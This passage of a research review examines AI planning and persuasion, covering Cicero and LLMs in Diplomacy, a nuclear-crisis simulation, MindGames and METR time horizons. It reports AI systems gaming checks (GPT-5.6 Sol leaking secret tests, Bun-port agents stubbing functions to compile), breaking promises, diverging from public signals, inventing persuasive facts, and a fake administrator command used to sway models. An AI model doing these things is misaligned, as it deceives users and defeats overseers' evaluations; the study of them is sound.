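The researchers then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in all the other seats. Cicero won 20, partly because it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had had the same chance, it would have won about 14. Cicero won from 20% of its seats, while people won from at most 6% of theirs. The gap in final supply centres was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 and people 1.0. For Italy, they were almost level, at 4.1 and 3.9.

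To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient gave an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient hadn't planned. The last column of the table shows how often a message contained a commitment that its sender didn't keep.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
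|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at changing another person's mind. Part of the difference may be prejudice against machines. These players knew that a computer was in the game, and by the end they could usually tell which powers it controlled, so they may have taken its suggestions less seriously than the same words from a person. Nobody in the 2022 league had that reason to discount Cicero's messages.

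Together, the experiments suggest that Cicero was very strong at tactics and mediocre at persuasion. Its wins are weak evidence that it could change what other players wanted to do, which is one half of social planning. They are better evidence of the other half, predicting what others will do and choosing a good response.

### Whether Cicero deceived

The Washington Post wrote that Cicero was "adept at negotiation and trickery", while Bakhtin and colleagues described its messages as "largely honest and helpful". The two descriptions can be reconciled because Cicero's honesty applied to only part of what it said.

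Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the orders it planned to give, and it had no step for inventing a false plan and arguing for it. But it could change its plan after sending a message without telling the other player. It could also conceal an attack, because its last filter removed messages that would reveal one. For later turns, the intent came from the model that imitates people, so a promise about next year was a guess at what a human player would do rather than a plan Cicero had made.

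The small λ also meant that Cicero's promises only weakly constrained its moves. If the imitation model predicts that people will keep a certain promise 99% of the time, the formula favours keeping it by 0.003 × ln(0.99/0.01), or about 0.014. If values are shares of the final score, Cicero would break the promise for any gain above about 1.4 percentage points. It couldn't weigh that gain against the later loss of trust, because it didn't model how its messages affected relationships over a whole game.

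In practice, Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than people did, although the detector used for the table's last column is crude. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, it missed some others, and it couldn't detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had promised a specific move. People's impressions were no more reliable. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, but they caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

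Whether this was deception depends on the definition. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment as deception even without intent to deceive, because it changes what the listener believes and does. By that standard Cicero deceived people, though less often than they deceived each other. If deception requires a plan to make someone believe something false, these experiments don't show that Cicero deceived anyone. The closest its design comes to such a plan is the filter that hid attacks, which human players would regard as ordinary discretion.

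### General language models at the same board

Cicero needed a custom planner and a large archive of games. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports surpassing Cicero with a language model trained on 1.5% as much data. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time instead of the whole army at once. Models without special training had more difficulty. Of those tested in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal, single-player version of the game.

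A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) enabled models as small as 24 billion parameters to play complete games with negotiation. Its harness describes the board in words, lists every legal order, and gives each model a private diary and a record of which powers it classes as friends or enemies. Each model played France in 20 games, with the small model Devstral-Small playing the other six powers.

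A model's score was the number of years it survived, up to 25, plus its supply centres and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi K2 with 40.6, and the smallest models scored around 30. If each model received the full 25 points for survival, o3 earned about 16 points from centres and bonuses, and the weakest models earned four to six. No people took part, so these scores don't show how the models compare with human players or with Cicero.

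The models often made basic mistakes. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold, or stay in place, 59% of the time. A more aggressive prompt, with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", reduced that to 24%. With the same prompt, which supplied a piece of strategy the model hadn't found for itself, Devstral-Small went from 3 wins in 10 games as France to 9 in 10.

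Negotiation may even have hurt the best model, o3. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations with other players made o3 less likely to take their territory. With 20 games in each condition, the change could also be luck.

To study broken promises, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out promises made by four models, over eight games each, and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 51%. The rates varied more by type of promise than by model:

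| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues see an "emergent understanding of strategic cost" in this pattern, since the models mostly kept promises that required little of them. Incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires a correctly written order that matches the ally's move. The models often got these orders wrong, and the judge counted any failure to act as a broken promise. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages, because most messages contain no promise.

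Another experiment tested persuasion within a single round. One model played Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and tried to improve its standing with six copies of Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A message posing as an administrator's command to obey shifted the recipients' attitudes more than twice as far as any honest or dishonest argument, but this is stronger evidence of Mistral-Small's weakness than of the persuading models' social planning.

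### Nuclear crises between two models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined the same questions in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of rival states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both players acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The player whose action was more aggressive gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level moves also carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the player who made the move knew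 it was an accident.

Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, while the others could run for 40. The win counts below exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched the signal | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 64% |
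| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 79% |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

The rules and scenarios explain some of this aggression. The bolder player gains territory, so conceding almost always means losing ground, and no third party can reward restraint. The scenario texts also encourage aggression. According to one, the side that strikes first will probably survive and hesitation means annihilation. One of the two leaders is described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, which probably helps explain why models in that role wrote about using unpredictability as a tool.

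Alliances appear only in the scenario texts. A scenario may warn that allies are watching and will defect if the player looks weak, but there are no actual allies who could defect. Payne's crises therefore can't test the central skill of Diplomacy, which is keeping a partner while planning for the partnership to end.

In Payne's game, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as deliberate trust-building followed by deception. But according to his detailed description of the turn, players saw each other's signals only after moving. Unlike a false promise in Diplomacy, a false signal therefore couldn't mislead anyone about the move it came with, and could only affect later turns through the player's reputation.

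The models were fairly good at predicting one another. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, on a scale from −95 to 1,000. The models made their worst errors near deadlines. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", then predicted another threat. GPT-5.2's next move, with the accident added, was all-out nuclear war. Gemini had correctly described this possibility but didn't use it in its forecast, much as the start-up agents wrote good rules in their notes and then ignored them.

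### How long the plans lasted

In the "regime survival" scenario, GPT-5.2 was restrained against Gemini for 18 turns and often did less than it threatened. On turn 19 of 20, it ordered a wave of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. This would be strategic and social planning over 18 turns if GPT-5.2 had meant to lull Gemini from the start.

An agent that dislikes escalation and looks only one or two turns ahead could make the same moves. Under the deadline rules, whoever holds more territory at the end wins, so such an agent will stay restrained while it still has time and strike when the alternative is certain defeat, even if it never planned the surprise. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 intended it. Agents also have little future left to protect in the last turns, as with the shop agents' price agreements. In one game with no scenario deadline, Claude signalled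 a minor nuclear move on turn 40, the last possible turn, but instead threatened to destroy cities.

Deadlines probably changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would have happened only about 3% of the time. However, the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories, so the deadlines may not have been the cause.

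None of these studies directly measures whether a plan survived for more than a few turns. Duffy and colleagues checked promises only against the next orders, although their models kept diaries that might have revealed longer plans. They found that most models came to regard the other powers as enemies as their own territory grew, which suggests that alliances weakened over a game, but they don't report how long any alliance lasted. Payne's memory panel shows the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and major betrayals for longer, but not the player's own goals. A simple addition would be to have each model write a plan on turn 5, hidden from the opponent, and then check on turn 15 whether the model was still following it or had a good reason to stop.

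## Persuading a person or an agent over several turns

A Diplomacy player can win an ally by working out what the ally believes and wants, or simply by sounding friendly and confident. The game's result doesn't show which method the player used. Even Cicero, which predicted how its messages would change other players' orders, was worse than people at changing minds. Researchers can test the ability to work out a listener's beliefs and wants separately by using a listener that responds only to relevant facts.

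### One round of MindGames

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built such a listener for a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, their development speed and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target starts out knowing only five. The persuader has eight messages to move the target to a particular proposal and can't give false information.

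The target is a program that assigns a positive, negative or zero value to each of the three things and chooses the proposal with the highest total value. It answers questions about these values and the information it has, but never provides either unless asked.

In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The target likes public trust and dislikes fast development. The rest of the round in the table is invented but fits the rules. A change the target likes scores +1 and one it dislikes scores −1. The target doesn't care about safety, so safety isn't in the table.

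| Proposal | Development speed | Public trust | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls (target doesn't know) | No change | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Falls (target doesn't know) | Rises (target doesn't know) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Rises (target doesn't know) | Rises | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A good persuader who starts with no information about the target could play the round like this:

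1. It asks what the target knows, and finds out which four facts are missing.
2. It asks what the target likes and dislikes.
3. It works out that C leads by one point and that two of the missing facts would put A ahead.
4. It reveals that A slows development. A and C are now level, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice.
5. It reveals that C speeds development up. The target switches to A.
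6. It says nothing about B, because the two missing facts about B would together make B the winner.

If the target had liked fast development, the same two facts would have lowered A to −1 and raised C to 2. So the persuader has to know what the target wants before it can choose which facts to reveal.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are useful, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance that it reveals both useful facts and neither harmful one is

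P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts, and the second is the chance of including both useful ones if the harmful ones are avoided. P is 2.5% for two facts, peaks at 7.5% for six and falls to 3.4% for twelve. Moore and colleagues rounded the peak up to 10% and used that as the chance level.

### Known and hidden beliefs

The game has two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, so a single well-chosen message can win. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about these. Both conditions require planning which facts to reveal, but the hidden one also requires planning how to find out the target's beliefs and preferences.

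In the 2025 study, 124 people played 199 revealed and 202 hidden games. The main model was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), compared games played by OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, with the same human games. Each model played about 200 games in each condition.

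| Persuader | Success, revealed | Success, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | about 18% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

People did better than chance in the hidden condition (p < 0.001) and beat o1-preview by 11 points (p = 0.006). In the revealed condition, o1-preview beat people by 56 points (p < 0.001). Both models did much better when they could see the target's mental state. People did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

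The 18% figure is People's 29% minus the reported 11 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives o1-preview's gain between conditions as 68%, which would put its hidden score at 10% if it means percentage points. The paper reports that o1-preview did no better than chance (p = 0.133). But 18% of 200 games is 36 wins, which a simple test would put well above the 10% chance rate, so the paper's conclusion depends on a statistical model that lets success vary between the five cover stories. The result for o3 is clearer because its 6% is below chance.

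Both models were better than people at using beliefs that were shown to them, but worse at discovering hidden ones. A test like the one with Sam and the ball would not reveal this difference, because the story states everything Sam saw.

Humans didn't score well either, though individual participants ranged from winning every game to winning none. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't fully understand the instructions. That would also explain why being shown the target's mental state didn't help them.

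### Why the models failed to find out

In the hidden condition, people asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while the models in the 2025 study did so in at most 23%. On average, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts in its first message and people revealed 0.5. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

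The newer o3 asked 4.7 questions a game, not far below people's 6.1, but it revealed 5.3 facts a game while people revealed 2.5. In one game it sent three messages praising proposal A for raising development speed and public trust. Only the reply to its fourth message showed that the target disliked both. It lost after then claiming that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing", a number that doesn't exist in the game.

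Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves. They acknowledge that limits in planning or memory, or a target much less forthcoming than a person, could produce the same scores.

One of their own earlier results favours a narrower explanation. In a version of the hidden game that made the persuader choose explicitly between revealing a fact and asking a question, Moore and colleagues found that o1-preview won 80% of games, about the same as in the revealed condition. It won 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game. Each of these tests had only 20 games, but a model that couldn't reason about beliefs should not have done so well in either. It seems that o1-preview could use the answers but often didn't plan to get them. The start-up agents that accepted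 contracts without inspecting them made a similar mistake. (On formal puzzles, too, a model improved when researchers supplied the results of a search it did badly itself.)

Neither MindGames study includes a model newer than o3. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on a related skill, in which the agent had to give a character a particular belief by moving objects and directing people rather than through conversation. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people, though it was less reliable when the context changed. An agent can't succeed at these tasks through eloquence, so they provide better evidence of planning around beliefs than a persuasive chat would. But the agent doesn't have to ask anyone about their preferences, which is where o1-preview and o3 went wrong.

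### Debating champions and professional fundraisers

AI systems persuade human listeners very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

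| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. AI led them by 3.1 to 6.1 points (95% interval).

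Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their past conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI's was still 4.1 points higher.

In the fourth experiment, each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is fairly precise (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers,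 and they may be more persuasive in other settings.

Most of the effect on attitudes didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

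### Persuasion by volume

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. These are correlations between group averages, and the limit changed length and speed together, so they don't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasive effect.

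Making many claims can substitute for knowing the listener. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of touching on something that matters to this person. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, and with 37 claims it is 98%. A persuader who asked good questions first might double the chance per claim to 20%, but with time for only six claims would reach 74%. The percentages per claim are invented, and this is only one of several explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues consider. Another is that a long list of claims may make the case look strong.

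This works because an irrelevant claim does little harm to a persuader's case in an ordinary chat. In MindGames, two of the nine facts hurt the persuader's case, so a persuader that keeps talking eventually undermines it.

The AI systems didn't choose to persuade by providing information. Their prompt told them to, because an earlier study had found that strategy most effective. They may still have taken listeners' beliefs into account by adapting their claims to what people wrote, and listeners felt less understood when the AI had to be brief.

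### The same game with human listeners

In their follow-up, Moore and colleagues replaced the MindGames program with people. In one experiment, these people played a role with assigned preferences, and in another they followed their own preferences. Success below means the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

| Listener | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
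| Person playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own views | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own views | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

With role-players, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game, yet it won half of them. Its leads in the hidden condition could be chance, but those in the revealed condition are statistically significant. The samples are small, and the 94% figure comes from 18 games. Moore and colleagues dropped about half the completed games in the first experiment and more in the second, because the listener's initial choice didn't match their supposed preferences.

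They then calculated what the original program would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden role-playing games, o3's facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, so something other than well-chosen facts must have persuaded the listeners.

Some of what o3 told listeners was made up. When one listener asked how a proposal for ocean energy would help marine life, o3 described turbine frames that act as artificial reefs and a fund for restoring kelp and coral. Neither was part of the game, but the listener chose that proposal.

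Some of o3's success in persuading people may have been ordinary cooperation, since it often persuaded them without making anyone worse off. When two choices are equally good for the listener, the program keeps its old choice, while a person can agree with the persuader without losing anything. In the role-playing games, people and the program would have chosen differently 39% of the time. In about half of those cases the two choices were equally good for the listener, and in the rest the person's choice was better.

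Human persuaders also scored 2% in this recalculation, although people had won 29% of hidden games against the real program. They evidently can plan around a listener's beliefs, but mostly don't when the listener is a cooperative person. A low recalculated score therefore shows how a persuader won, but not whether it is capable of such planning. The evidence against o3's ability is its 6% win rate against the program.

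### An experiment to tell them apart

A direct test would combine the two designs. Listeners would first fill in a questionnaire about what they know and care about. Four versions of the same AI system would then try to persuade them, all with the same limits on length and speed, so that volume couldn't decide the result:

- The first sees the listener's answers.
- The second sees another person's answers, labelled as this listener's.
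- The third sees no answers but can ask questions.
- The fourth sees no answers and can't ask questions.

If the system did no better in the first version than in the second, it would be persuading without making good use of the listener's beliefs. If it did better in the first than in the second, but no better in the third than in the fourth, it could use beliefs but not discover them, as in MindGames. A system that planned well around beliefs would do nearly as well in the third version as in the first. Some of the available facts would have to attract certain listeners and put others off, since otherwise the best plan would be to say everything.

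The test would need far more conversations than the MindGames studies had with human listeners. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the slowed-down AI with the coached debaters, they had more than 1,000 conversations in each group, and their margin of error was still about 1.7 points.

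## Long software and research projects

A software project can run for weeks, and a computer can check much of the work along the way. METR uses software tasks to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

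### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long.
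2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The people have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project, so METR thinks its times are too long for someone who does. Leaving out failed attempts probably shortens the times, because the people who gave up might have needed much longer.

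The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, rounds to 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. For p to be 80% at 27 minutes, (27/289)ᵏ has to equal 0.25, which makes k about 0.585. The rest of the curve follows:

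| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute, as in the earlier arithmetic on long plans, an agent with the same 50% point would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks and 0.3% of 40-hour tasks.

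The curve is probably this flat because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 22% for a 40-hour task is therefore closer to meaning that the model can do about one in five such tasks than that it has a one-in-five chance at any of them. The figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the lengths at which the model was reliable.

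*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time a person takes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch also makes an 80% horizon of 27 minutes hard to trust, because if a model succeeds about 80% of the time on everything from 2 to 30 minutes, a few different results could move that horizon a long way.

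### Above 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, but a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and a very strong model presumably doesn't fail often enough on these tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as about four hours. That figure is probably more reliable, since it lies well inside the range the tasks cover.

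Cheating has become another problem. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and scored the runs that involved it.

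METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review.

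### Working time is not foresight

A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works or how far ahead it plans. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up in stages. A task that takes a person two hours may take an agent only a handful of actions.

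In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the number of steps a task requires from METR's measure, which is how long the task takes a human. Neither measures how far ahead the agent plans. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. An agent could do much of that work by fixing whichever fault it currently sees, which is close to a greedy policy. Designing a database that must support next year's features might take the same number of hours but would need far more lookahead.

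METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. The parts of a long task in its set have to be connected, so an agent that finishes such a task has probably chosen some intermediate goals and kept track of them. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence of strategic planning, though only indirect.

METR's tasks are well specified, so the final goal is always clear, and a program can score the work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

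### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Until 2026 it was written mostly in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to decide when to release each piece of memory. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, moved the whole project to Rust with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

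The Zig code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner estimates that a rewrite would have taken a small team a year, during which users would have had no new features or bug fixes. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the rewrite took 11 days in May.

He settled two questions before any agent wrote code. He decided to replace the code all at once rather than gradually, based on his experience of porting an earlier program by hand. To keep Bun the same program, he chose a translation that followed the old code closely and left improvements for later. He called these "the only two big questions" and described everything else as "tactics."

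| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave Zig, and for which language | Sumner |
| Whether to port all at once, and whether to redesign | Sumner |
| How to express Zig patterns in Rust | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of discussion |
| How long each piece of memory has to last | Claude, with two Claude reviewers; Sumner read the result |
| How to untangle parts that depended on each other in a circle | Claude, after Sumner's own preparation fell short |
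| How to translate each file and fix each error | Claude, with two Claude reviewers |
| What counted as an acceptable fix | Sumner, by changing the agents' instructions |

"Tactics" somewhat understates the planning in some of the later rows. Claude did much of the work of dividing the program into about 100 parts without circular dependencies, and that division affects everything built afterwards. But Sumner had already decided what the finished program should do, and he gave the agents an ordered list of subgoals that were each easy to check. They had to get the code to compile, then to start, then to run simple commands, then to pass the tests on one machine and finally on six combinations of operating system and processor.

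The agents used the checks to decide what to do next. Once the code was ready to compile, the compiler produced about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 copies of Claude. Bun's test suite came next, with about a million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they ran on the new version unchanged. In the first full run on the build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and a day and a half after that, all of them passed on Linux.

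An agent with feedback like this needs little foresight. If a change breaks something, a test usually fails within minutes or hours, whereas in the simulated software company it took weeks to find out that customers were leaving. The agent can also undo a bad change.

The agents still found ways to game the feedback. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. METR counts much the same behaviour as cheating. Others wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

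Each reviewer saw only the changed code, with none of the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found a bug that the Rust compiler had not flagged. The code handed an object to a library to close later, but Rust freed the object's memory immediately, so the library would have kept using freed memory.

The agents coordinated poorly at first. Two minutes into the main run, they were setting aside and deleting one another's unfinished work with commands that affected the whole project. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. He supervised the project throughout, spending most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process.

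According to Sumner, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked his own installation and found signs of the Rust code, including a Bun version number newer than any public release. This is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that it fixed the original problem, because the Zig version ran the same suite and still crashed. The first Rust version also kept some code marked "unsafe", in which the compiler relaxes its checks.

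Under METR's rule about splitting, the port counts as less than a team-year task. The average file has about 370 lines, and one agent could translate it with little knowledge of the other files. Much of the project was therefore a very large number of short tasks, which Sumner coordinated through his instructions and the stages he had set.

### Research without a test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

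Since the agents could do the engineering, they presumably went wrong in choosing what to test or in interpreting the results. No existing test suite could have shown them that they were on the wrong track. With only two cases, it's hard to say which kind of decision goes wrong more often. The judges had also written the questions themselves, and may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own.

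In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. The company added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed a person to intervene.

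An update followed in November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Type of task | March 2026 | November update |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| All tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
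| Monitoring the training of models | – | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | – | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | – | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for engineering, much of which consists of carrying out somebody else's plan, so these figures don't fit neatly with the idea that people choose plans and agents carry them out. Bun's agents had an old version to copy and a million checks, neither of which exists for a new training environment.

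OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The table understates the progress if they began delegating harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents get wrong.

Naam uses the same data to argue that METR's charts mislead people about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the corresponding benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

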